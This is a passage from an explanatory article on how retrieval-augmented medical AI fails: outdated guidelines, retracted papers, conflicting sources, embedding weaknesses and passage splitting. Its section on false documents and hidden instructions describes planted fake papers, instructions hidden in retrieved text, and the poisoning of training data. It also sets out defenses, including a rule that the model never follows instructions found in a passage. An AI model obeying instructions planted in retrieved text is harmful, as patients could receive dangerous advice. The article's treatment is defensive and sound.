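- **2021:** Do not offer graded exercise therapy to people with ME/CFS.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses embeddings that contain a 1 for each word in the text and a 0 for every other word. The numerator of the cosine formula is then the number of shared words, and the length of each embedding is the square root of its number of words. The question and the 2007 version have 11 words each and share eight, so the score is 8/√(11 × 11) = 0.73. The 2021 version has ten words and shares seven with the question, so its score is 7/√(11 × 10) = 0.67. The withdrawn version ranks first because it shares the word "mild" with the question. The new version applies to all patients, so it doesn't mention severity.

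Real embedding models capture more than shared words, but two such similar sentences may still score close together, and neither score depends on the year. The error then develops as follows:

1. The developer adds the 2021 guideline and leaves the 2007 one in the collection.
2. The software splits both into passages. The year is on the title page, so the passages with the recommendations do not contain it.
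3. The search ranks the 2007 passage first. If k is 1, the language model receives only that passage. If k is 5, it may receive both versions undated, perhaps with old leaflets that repeat the 2007 advice.
4. The model follows its instruction to answer from the passages, and recommends the withdrawn treatment with a genuine citation.

The third step is most likely to go wrong soon after a reversal, when older papers still outnumber newer ones. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* gives the example of stents for stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. In the years just after the COURAGE trial challenged their use, a search would have returned more papers in favor of stents than against them.

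Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance, 87 of them medical, and considered only questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval. They then gave the model one outdated document and asked again. GPT-5.5 got 74 of its 83 previously correct medical answers wrong, or 89%. When four other models received current documents, they followed them in 97–100% of trials. The models were poor at judging whether a document still applied.

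The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt presented an outdated document neutrally, the document overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. Developers often give similar instructions to stop a model from answering from memory. These instructions may reduce made-up answers, but they make outdated passages more dangerous.

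In this test, the models were given an outdated document but no current one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic mixture in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, using 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a difference between two versions of a real guideline. Without search tools, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 79.7% of the time. One set of tools raised this to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. Guan and colleagues closely examined one failure in which the search found the right guideline but a separate web search added other documents. They blame the conflict between these sources, though one case can't establish how common this is.

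### Keeping the collection current

| Remedy | Effect in the ME/CFS example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date label | Shows "2007" beside the passage | The model may follow the passage anyway |
| Status label | Shows "withdrawn in 2021, do not use" | Somebody has to record the status correctly |
| Ranking by date | Moves the 2007 passage down | A new leaflet can repeat old advice |
| Filtering by status | Keeps the search from returning the 2007 passage | Unlabeled copies still get through |
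| Removal on replacement | Deletes the 2007 guideline and its embeddings | The system can't explain past treatment |
| Named owner | Makes one person responsible for the switch | Fails if that person leaves or has no time |
| Review interval | Catches a replacement that the owner missed | Old advice stays in use between reviews |

A publication date is a weak safeguard by itself. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and outdated the second. The models changed their answers only slightly. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A useful label therefore gives the date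 the advice stopped applying and the name of its replacement, and it has to appear in the text the language model receives, not only in the database.

Ranking by date also helps only a little. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that combined relevance with recency on sets of one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could raise the ranking of an outdated document.

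Filtering stops any passage marked as withdrawn from reaching the language model, however well it matches the question. But a new guideline may replace only part of an old one, so the developer should mark individual recommendations as well as whole documents. Filtering by age would be a mistake, because an old recommendation may still be current.

Removing old versions is safest for questions about what to do now. But doctors also ask about the past, such as why a patient received graded exercise therapy in 2015. Language models answer such questions poorly from their training alone. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the recommendation in an earlier version of a guideline, it was right 37.7% of the time without search tools and at best 51.9% with them. A reasonable compromise is to move old versions from the main index to a separate archive, which the system searches only when a question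 concerns an earlier date.

All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing that a guideline has changed. If a collection holds N guidelines, publishers replace each one every L months on average, and the owner checks every T months, then a replaced guideline stays in use for T/2 months on average. The expected number of outdated guidelines at any time is

N × T / (2L)

If 200 guidelines last an average of five years, about 40 become outdated each year. A yearly review therefore leaves about 20 outdated guidelines in the collection on average, while a monthly review leaves fewer than two. Automatic alerts from publishers could shorten the delay further, but a person still has to decide which recommendations have changed.

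### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when serious errors or misconduct make its findings unreliable. The paper's text stays much the same, so a similarity search is as likely to return the paper after the retraction as before.

Language models can't reliably recall that a paper has been retracted when the source document doesn't mention it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. Depending on the model, they wrongly classed 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. False claims of retraction were rare, with 28 in a test of 34,070 other papers.

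Products with access to literature databases also handled retracted papers poorly. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The questions ranged from asking for an overview of the topic to asking why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, did so for none. In overviews and lists of relevant articles, the tools included the retracted paper without warning in two to eight of the 15 cases. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some research tools rely on databases that their operators do not regularly synchronize with PubMed.

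Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half of those cases. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, mainly because it fabricated references in 82 answers. Answering the questions correctly practically required citing the retracted papers, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary clinical use. None of the three studies measured how often a retracted paper led to wrong treatment advice.

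The remedy is fairly simple because other sources record whether a paper has been retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that both the publisher and PubMed had clearly marked a breast cancer paper retracted in May 2025. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend automatic checks against PubMed or Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The system should repeat these checks after indexing a paper, since a retraction may come years later. Uploaded files need the same checks because a PDF saved before the retraction contains no notice of it. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* identifies uploaded files as a blind spot.

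### Current sources that disagree

Source documents can still contradict each other after the outdated and retracted ones are removed. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes conflicts to separate organizations, different publication dates and, most importantly, patients with several diseases. Two guidelines can each be right about one disease but unsafe when a doctor applies both to the same patient, and choosing a single "best" passage cannot resolve that conflict.

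Developers can record known disagreements between guidelines in advance. ARCagent has a register of four, covering graded exercise, cognitive behavioral therapy, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. For each disagreement, the register lists each guideline's position and the phrases that should trigger a check. If a question contains one of these phrases and the retrieved passages take different positions, the software adds an instruction to the prompt for the language model to attribute each position to its source. A clinician can edit the register without rebuilding the index.

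On questions about conflicting guidelines, the automated judge gave ARCagent 92.5%. A version without the full conflict-aware ranking scored 86.2%, slightly below the 87.6% for Grok-4.20 with no retrieval. These scores call for caution too, because the human ratings showed no overall advantage for ARCagent. The design could also hide a disagreement between guidelines from a doctor who words a question unusually, because the software lowers the rank of passages marked as conflicting when the question does not contain a trigger phrase.

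### False documents and hidden instructions

Outdated guidelines and most conflicting ones were written in good faith, but someone may also plant false text where a medical AI will find it, to sell a product, spread a belief or cause harm. In one experiment, Swedish researchers invented an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the claims as fact, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

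*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a false document can change an answer. The study used 27 general health questions and 22 about COVID-19, for which assessors had already labeled real web pages as helpful or harmful. It also used false documents that a language model had written to look credible. The table shows how often GPT-5 reached the correct conclusion when the question was neutrally worded.

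| Document in the prompt | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Most damaging type of planted document | 2.6% | 31.1% |

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better because developers had focused more on that topic in training. If so, a model's resistance to false claims about a famous controversy is a poor predictor of how it will handle an obscure drug interaction.

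Helpful documents offer some protection against harmful ones. GPT-4.1 answered just 1.7% of general health questions correctly when given only the most damaging type of planted document, even when the questions were worded to favor the right answer. Adding one helpful document raised accuracy to between 39% and 45%, depending on the order of the documents. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy was often 100%. A developer could therefore reserve places in the top-k for passages from approved guidelines.

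An ordinary reranker did not provide this protection. Amirshahi and colleagues used one to choose the top ten passages from a mixed pool for the general health questions. Planted documents made up about three-quarters of the pool but 94% of the chosen passages, and GPT-4.1's accuracy was 13%. Few real collections would be so heavily contaminated, but the result shows that a false document written to match a question can look more relevant than a genuine one.

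Retrieved text can also contain instructions, such as to recommend a certain product or ignore a warning. The language model receives this text in the same prompt as the developer's instructions and may not distinguish between the two. Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* reports a simulation in which inserted instructions produced bad advice in 94.4% of moderate- or high-risk cases, although the simulation did not specifically test instructions in retrieved documents.

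The first defense is to restrict who can add or change documents, and to have a second person approve each change. The system should also record each passage's original source, the date, the person who added it and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. If somebody discovers a false document, the developer can use these records to remove all its passages and find the answers that cited them. Limiting web searches to approved sites helps only if outsiders cannot post on those sites.

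These controls are harder to apply to patient records because outside clinics, and sometimes patients, can add text to the records. The system should treat text retrieved from such sources, or from the web, as data. The developer can mark where each passage begins and ends, strip out invisible text and tell the model never to follow instructions in a passage. Since the model may still follow them, the software around it should also prevent retrieved text from triggering actions such as sending a message or changing a prescription.

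Another defense is to check a passage before the model relies on it. The system in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) prepares five candidate answers that use outside knowledge in different ways. It selects the answer based on retrieved evidence only if a separate judge finds that evidence trustworthy. Otherwise, it chooses a safer candidate. This takes more computing, and the judge can make mistakes.

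Controls on the source collection cannot remove false text that a model has already learned. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarizes a study in which researchers added false medical information to a widely used training dataset. A small amount was enough to produce harmful models.

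## What embedding models miss in clinical text

Even when the collection contains the right document, the search has to rank the right passage above similar ones. In dense retrieval, this depends on the embedding model, which may not separate two passages that differ by one important word. Some of these failures come from the model's training, and others may come from the limited information that one embedding can hold.

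### How an embedding model learns to search

Developers usually start with a model that has learned language by predicting missing words in a large body of text. They then train it for search through contrastive learning, using pairs of questions and passages that answer them. For each question, the training program also picks some wrong passages, often the answers to other questions. It adjusts the model so that the question's embedding moves closer to that of the right passage and further from those of the wrong ones.

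A common measure of the error that this training reduces is InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ)) ]

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between the question and the right passage, s₂ to sₙ are the question's similarities to the wrong passages, and τ is a small number that magnifies the differences. The fraction is the right passage's share of the total. The closer this share is to 100%, the closer the loss is to zero.

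Suppose the question concerns the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery. The right passage, on patients with symptoms, scores 0.7. A passage on patients without symptoms scores 0.6, and one on migraine scores 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the exponentials are about 1,097, 403 and 7, so the right passage has 73% of the total. Training pushes each wrong passage away in proportion to its share, so it pushes the passage on patients without symptoms about 55 times as strongly as the one on migraine. If both wrong passages had scored 0.2, the right passage would have had 99% of the total, and the model would have learned very little from the example. To learn fine clinical distinctions, a model therefore needs training examples that include near misses, which developers call hard negatives.

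A model trained to predict missing words in medical notes can learn that "chest" often precedes "pain" without learning which passage answers a question about chest pain, because predicting words does not require comparing whole texts. Developers can still get an embedding from such a model, usually by averaging the numbers it computes for each word. But the training does not teach the model to place a question's embedding near that of its answer, however much medical text it has processed.

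Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, compared 13 configurations of 11 models on three collections of 100 clinical documents each. GPT-4o wrote a keyword query and a natural-language query for each document, and only that document counted as correct. BERT-base, a general model trained only to predict words, had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.25. BGE-base, which has the same architecture but was also trained for search, scored 0.87. Training on biomedical or clinical text without search training helped much less, with BioBERT scoring 0.40 and ClinicalBERT 0.23. The models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search training.

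### When every text looks alike

Models without search training often produce embeddings that all point in nearly the same direction, which is called anisotropy. As a simplified example, suppose two unrelated texts have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the large first number they share outweighs the difference in the second. Subtracting the average embedding, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

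In Mikkelsen's experiment, two randomly chosen documents had an average similarity of 0.96 under BioBERT and 0.30 under BioLORD, a biomedical model trained to spread embeddings out. When all the scores are close together, small errors can reorder the passages, and nearly every passage passes a fixed cut-off such as 0.90. The closeness alone does not change the ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores.

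Average similarity is therefore a poor guide to search quality. Phi-3-mini, a general language model, had the highest average similarity, at 0.97, yet its MRR of 0.52 was higher than BioBERT's. BioLORD had the lowest average similarity but ranked documents less well than BGE-base.

Mikkelsen also looked for where retrieval deteriorates inside each model by repeating the searches with embeddings taken after every layer. Layers are the successive steps in which a model processes text, and there are 12 in BERT-base and 32 in the larger models tested. BGE-base's MRR was 0.40 after the first layer, fell to 0.11 by the fourth, and rose sharply in the last one or two layers to end at 0.87. BERT-base fell from 0.24 to 0.09 and recovered only to 0.25. Good and bad models both got worse in the middle layers, but the good ones recovered much more by the end. This fits contrastive learning, which measures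 the error only on the final embedding.

The pattern is less clear for large language models. Mikkelsen describes them as improving steadily with depth, but some of their scores drop sharply in the article's figures. BioMistral, a medical language model, scored 0.44 before the first layer, 0.04 after the eleventh and 0.42 at the end.

A developer can try to correct crowded embeddings without retraining the model. Mikkelsen tested whitening, which subtracts the average document embedding from each embedding and then rescales the results so that they spread equally in every direction. Mikkelsen calculated the correction from 80 documents and tested it on the other 20, repeating this until every document had been in the test group.

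| Model | Search training | Medical text | MRR | MRR after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | No | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ClinicalBERT | No | Yes | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| BioBERT | No | Yes | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| E5-Mistral | Yes | No | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| BioLORD | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MedCPT | Yes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| BGE-base | Yes | No | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Whitening raised the MRR of all seven configurations that started below 0.7 and slightly lowered it for the six that started near 0.8 or above. The best score among the seven after whitening, 0.73, was still below the lowest score among the six before whitening. A label such as "trained for search" does not guarantee good retrieval. For example, E5-Mistral scored 0.32 with its recommended settings and 0.66 with a different averaging method and no instruction text.

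The whitening results are uncertain because 80 documents are too few to estimate how embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers vary. For several models, changing one setting turned a gain into a loss, but the stronger group lost accuracy at every setting. A hospital would therefore do better to choose a model that already searches well than to use whitening to repair a weak one.

### Distinctions that similarity can blur

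An embedding model can score well on search overall and still make errors on particular kinds of wording. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) compared short medical phrases automatically by measuring their cosine similarity with two general embedding models and one trained on medical text. The table shows some of their phrase pairs and other distinctions for which no measurement was found.

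| Distinction | Pair | MiniLM (general) | MPNet (general) | EmbeddingGemma (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Evidence of tumour / No evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Negation | History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Synonyms | Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Abbreviation | Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
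| Abbreviation | Congestive heart failure / CHF | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Number format | Stage II cancer / Stage 2 cancer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Related diagnoses | Lipoma / Atypical lipomatous tumour | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated body sites | Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Different numbers | 5 mg / 50 mg | None found | None found | None found |
| Side of the body | Left / Right | None found | None found | None found |
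| Time | Current / Past | None found | None found | None found |
| Related procedures | Endarterectomy / Stenting | None found | None found | None found |

All three models gave "Evidence of tumour" and its opposite a higher similarity score than "Heart attack" and its exact synonym. The medical model's score of 0.96 for the tumour pair looks worst, but its scores were generally high, including 0.77 for two unrelated parts of the body. These are single examples, so they show that an error can happen but not how often.

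Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how often embedding models place a general English sentence closer to its negation than to a sentence with a similar meaning. A program negated each sentence, for example by turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white." The models placed the original closer to its negation in about 23% of cases when people had rated the other sentence as nearly equivalent to the original, and in 52% when people had rated it as roughly equivalent with some important difference. This is a hard test because the negated sentences kept almost all the original words, but clinical notes contain many such pairs.

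High similarity between a statement and its negation can be useful in a search. If a doctor asks whether a scan showed a tumour, "No evidence of tumour" may be the right passage. The similarity is more dangerous when the negation describes which patients a recommendation covers, as in the carotid guideline's separate advice for patients with and without symptoms. If the language model receives both passages, it may still tell them apart. A program that uses similarity to remove duplicate passages could do more damage. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would treat the two tumour statements as duplicates, based on the medical model's scores, and delete one.

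Cao proposes a correction for negation that requires no retraining. Cosine similarity is a sum with one contribution from each position in the embeddings. Using example sentences, their paraphrases and their negations, Cao calculates how much each position helps to score the paraphrase above the negation, then gives the most helpful positions more weight. This improved the models' handling of negation. But Cao recommends the weights only for tasks that depend on negation and the original embeddings for other tasks, because a search also needs to match the topic. Spaanderman and colleagues suggest recording facts like the presence of a tumour in fixed categories, instead of using similarity, when negation matters.

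Abbreviations cause the opposite error, in which terms with the same meaning get a low score. The medical model was much better than the general ones at matching "RCC" with "Renal cell carcinoma," but its score for that pair was 0.74, still below its score of 0.77 for "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck." Writing out abbreviations before the search avoids this problem if the software can identify which meaning applies.

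The cancer-stage example shows only that the models recognized two ways of writing the same number, not that they can distinguish stage 2 from stage 3, or 5 mg from 50 mg. They may not, because two ten-word sentences that differ only in the dose share nine words. In the simple word-count embeddings from the ME/CFS example, their similarity would be 9/10 = 0.90. The same arithmetic applies to sentences that differ only in "left" or "right," or to two carotid recommendations that differ only in the name of the procedure. Real embedding models may do better or worse, so a developer should test such pairs directly. Time is even harder to capture because the relevant date is often missing from the passage, as it was with the superseded guideline.

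Lipoma and atypical lipomatous tumour, by contrast, have related names but different clinical significance. A lipoma is a benign fatty lump, while an atypical lipomatous tumour can grow back after surgery. Both general models scored this pair higher than the synonyms "Heart attack" and "Myocardial infarction," while the medical model scored the synonyms higher.

### Finding evidence that disagrees

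Negation matters most when a system has to find evidence against a statement. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to do this for a public competition, the TREC 2025 BioGen track. For each sentence in a medical answer, the system had to find up to three PubMed papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. The competition provided no labeled examples, so they developed the system on SciFact, a set of 5,183 research abstracts with labeled scientific claims. They tested five designs on 124 supported and 64 contradicted claims.

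| Design | MRR, support | MRR, contradiction | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 without a negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.649 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval combined | 0.859 | 0.385 | 0.698 |
| Dense retrieval with 25 negated queries | 0.988 | 0.023 | 0.660 |
| Dense retrieval with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.790 |

The dense method that scored 0.023 sent 25 reworded queries for each claim, such as "no effect of" followed by the claim, then ranked the results with a formula that rewarded contradiction and penalized agreement. Sahoo and colleagues blame the low score partly on embeddings that could not distinguish negated statements from positive ones. Their own comparison makes this explanation doubtful, because dense retrieval with a simple negation filter scored 0.766, slightly more than BM25 with the same filter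 and far more than BM25 without it (0.109).

The scoring formula probably caused much of the failure. In one example, the claim was that the protein ALDH1 was associated with better breast cancer outcomes, while an abstract linked it to poor prognosis. A language model scored the contradiction between the two texts at 0.99 in one direction and 0.00 in the other, for an average of 0.50. The penalty for agreement then lowered the abstract's final score to 0.27, even though it clearly contradicted the claim.

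The design that Sahoo and colleagues chose searches separately for support and contradiction:

1. To find support, BM25 retrieves 100 abstracts, a reranker reorders them and the system keeps the top three.
2. To find contradiction, BM25 retrieves 1,000 abstracts, because contradictions are rarer.
3. The software splits these abstracts into sentences and keeps only those containing one of 23 kinds of negation phrase, such as "no evidence of."
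4. A language model trained on clinical text judges whether each remaining sentence contradicts the claim, and the system returns the first three that do.

While the detection of contradiction improved, BM25's support score fell from 0.927 without the filter to 0.810 in the final design. The cause is unclear because the final design also takes its supporting abstracts from a pool of 100 instead of 500 and reranks them. Sahoo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed how much text the final design judged at once. With whole abstracts instead of single sentences, it scored 0.915 on support but only 0.156 on contradiction. The filter can also miss papers that contradict a claim without using a negation phrase, for example by reporting shorter survival when the claim is that survival is longer.

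The final design's advantage over filtered dense retrieval was only 0.011, which could be chance with 188 claims. Sahoo and colleagues had a stronger practical reason for choosing BM25, because a dense index of PubMed's 30 million documents would have needed far more memory and computing. In the competition, an automated judge gave their system an F1 score of 53.5 out of 100 for support but only 8.6 for contradiction. F1 combines precision with the share of relevant papers found. The contradiction score was still the second best of any team, so a medical AI that reports no opposing evidence may have failed to find it.

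### How many combinations an embedding can represent

Better training could in principle fix many of these errors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that another limit would remain, because each embedding has a fixed number of entries, called its dimension.

Their theorem concerns n passages and every possible set of k of them. Suppose that for each set there must be a question that ranks exactly those passages as its top-k, and that the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. The dimension d then has to satisfy

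d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. If the dimension is smaller, at least one set can never come back with that gap, whatever the question.

The proof is a packing argument. Each set of passages needs its own question embedding, and the required gap means that any two of these embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Since a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the smaller balls fit.

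Vach and colleagues made 490 passages from the carotid guideline, which gives about 231 billion possible sets of five (k = 5). With a gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 11 dimensions, and common embedding models have 768 or more.

The formula gives only a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also estimated how many passages embeddings could handle in practice. Without using any text, they had a program directly adjust the numbers in every question and passage embedding so that each possible pair of passages would rank first for its own question. For each of several small dimensions, they added passages until the program failed, then extrapolated the resulting curve to the dimensions of real models.

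| Embedding dimension | Estimated number of passages before some pairs fail |
|---|---|
| 512 | 500,000 |
| 768 | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 107 million |
| 4,096 | 250 million |

These figures depend heavily on the training method, so the table is an estimate for one method rather than a hard limit on the size of a collection. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, repeated the experiment with a different measure of error, the sigmoid loss, instead of InfoNCE. The dimension needed to retrieve every pair was close to five and hardly increased with the number of passages. Five is also the theoretical minimum for pairs, since 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k passages if the gap in scores between relevant and irrelevant passages may be tiny. For the largest possible gap, the required dimension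 grows roughly in proportion to k multiplied by the logarithm of the number of passages.

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT to see how well real embedding models handle many combinations. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like, with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct answers, and the questions cover nearly all possible pairs of 46 people. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in the top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. In a version with only the 46 relevant people, no embedding model found every correct description even in its top 20. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in that version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%.

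The dimension limit cannot explain the failures in the small version, because Weller and colleagues' program needed only 12 dimensions to represent all its combinations. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested the explanation more directly on 20 sets of questions, including LIMIT. They kept each model's document embeddings fixed and calculated an embedding for each question that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all the sets, the calculated embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The models' own question embeddings rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%.

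The documents were therefore mostly in usable positions, but the models had not learned where to place the questions. The 95% figure is a generous upper limit, though, because the calculation used the correct answers. After further training on LIMIT, one model answered its training questions perfectly but found only 7% of the correct documents for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning can be the obstacle in principle, by constructing a search task that a small network could perform perfectly but that a broad class of training methods could not learn in a reasonable time. In that task, changing one keyword in a question can completely change which documents are correct, much as adding "no" can in a clinical question.

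The dimension limit is very unlikely to be the main problem for a hospital's guidelines. Even thousands of guideline passages are far below the smallest estimate in the table, and clinicians will never ask for most of the possible combinations. PubMed's 30 million documents exceed the estimates for 768 and 1,024 dimensions, but ordinary searches may still work. Bangachev and colleagues point out that a well-known 768-dimension model successfully searches about 20 million Wikipedia passages, more than ten times the estimate for its dimension.

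Larger collections also make search harder for other reasons. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that dense retrieval returns more false matches as an index grows. Mikkelsen saw a decline at a much smaller scale, in a follow-up test where the MRR of five configurations fell by an average of 0.10 to 0.25 when collections grew from 100 documents to 400 or 500. Questions with very many relevant documents may also reach the limit itself. The clear exception to Wikum and colleagues' 95% result was a collection of COVID-19 research in which a typical question had more than 500 relevant documents. A search for all the evidence on a treatment is closer to this case than a question about one recommendation is.

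Embedding models can retrieve poorly when a question combines several criteria, even from a small collection. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some patterns of relevance, a single embedding per text must be exponentially large, while several embeddings per text can be much smaller in total. They built a test called ANDOR from these patterns. Leading single-embedding models did poorly on it and improved only slightly with further training, while models that use several embeddings per text did consistently better.

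A doctor might ask for advice on patients over 70 with recent symptoms and either a high surgical risk or an artery that is hard to reach. No published result shows how often retrieval fails on such questions because of the patterns Agarwal and colleagues describe. A developer can reduce the risk of failure by searching for each criterion separately, or by storing facts such as symptom status as labels and filtering on them before comparing embeddings.

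## Choosing a retrieval method and testing it on local documents

Before choosing a search method, the developer has to decide how to split the documents into passages. The developer can then compare embedding models with BM25, add steps such as reranking, and test each combination on questions from the clinic. Local testing matters because a method that ranks first on one collection may do much worse on another.

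### Keeping a recommendation with its exception

Clinical texts often put an exception in the sentence after the instruction. Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, give an example from aftercare for nose surgery. Patients should start rinsing the nose with salt water (saline irrigation) once the splints are out, but not during active bleeding. Suppose the software puts these two sentences in different passages. In simplified wording, a patient's question and the passages might be:

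- **Question:** Can I start saline irrigation after splint removal?
- **Passage 1:** Start saline irrigation after splint removal.
- **Passage 2:** Do not irrigate during active bleeding.

In the simple word-count embeddings from the ME/CFS example, the question has eight words and passage 1 has six, all of them in the question. Passage 1 scores 6/√(8 × 6) = 0.87. Passage 2 scores 0 because "irrigate" and "irrigation" count as different words. Other passages about splints and saline can fill the rest of the top-k and keep passage 2 out. If the patient's nose is bleeding but the question doesn't mention it, the language model may then recommend rinsing and cite a genuine passage that supports the advice. A real embedding model would score passage 2 above 0 because of its topic, but passage 2 would still have to outrank other passages about rinsing.

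Keeping the two sentences together lowers the score to 6/√(8 × 12) = 0.61, because the combined passage has 12 words but still shares only six with the question. A short passage from elsewhere could now outrank it. Long passages preserve context, but they match a specific question less closely and bring more irrelevant text into the prompt.

*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two ways to ease this trade-off. In small-to-big splitting, the system searches short passages but gives the language model the longer passage around each match. Here it would match the first sentence at 0.87 and give the model both sentences. In sliding-window splitting, neighboring passages overlap.

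A short calculation shows how much overlap is enough. Suppose the software cuts passages of length L with an overlap of O, regardless of sentence boundaries. If a recommendation and its exception together have length u, and u is between O and L, the chance that no single passage contains both in full is

(u − O) / (L − O)

If passages are 1,000 characters long and a recommendation and its exception together span 200, the chance that no passage contains both in full is 20% without overlap, 11% with an overlap of 100 characters, and zero with an overlap of 200. But an overlap of 200 produces 25% more passages, and near-duplicates can take up places in the top-k.

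Tables raise the same problem, because the patients the rows apply to may be named in the title. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) compared whole recommendation tables with one passage per recommendation. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without retrieval, and a smaller model then checked each claim against five passages retrieved from European heart guidelines. The table shows how many genuine errors the smaller model flagged over three runs.

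| Passages | Search limited to | Errors flagged, counting repeats | Distinct errors flagged, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | No limit | 63 | 42 |
| One recommendation each | No limit | 72 | 42 |
| One recommendation each | The right guideline | 71 | 43 |
| One recommendation each | The right guideline and section | 78 | 47 |

Splitting the tables raised the count of flagged errors only because the checker flagged some errors more often. The number of distinct errors changed only with the filters, and the section filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the section from which the researchers had written each question. A real system would have to guess the section or ask the user. All these differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, since a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the distinct errors.

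A developer who splits a table should copy its title, its column headings and any heading above it that limits its scope into each passage. In the carotid guideline, the list of situations that favor surgery would then still be marked as applying only to patients with symptoms.

### Why studies disagree about splitting

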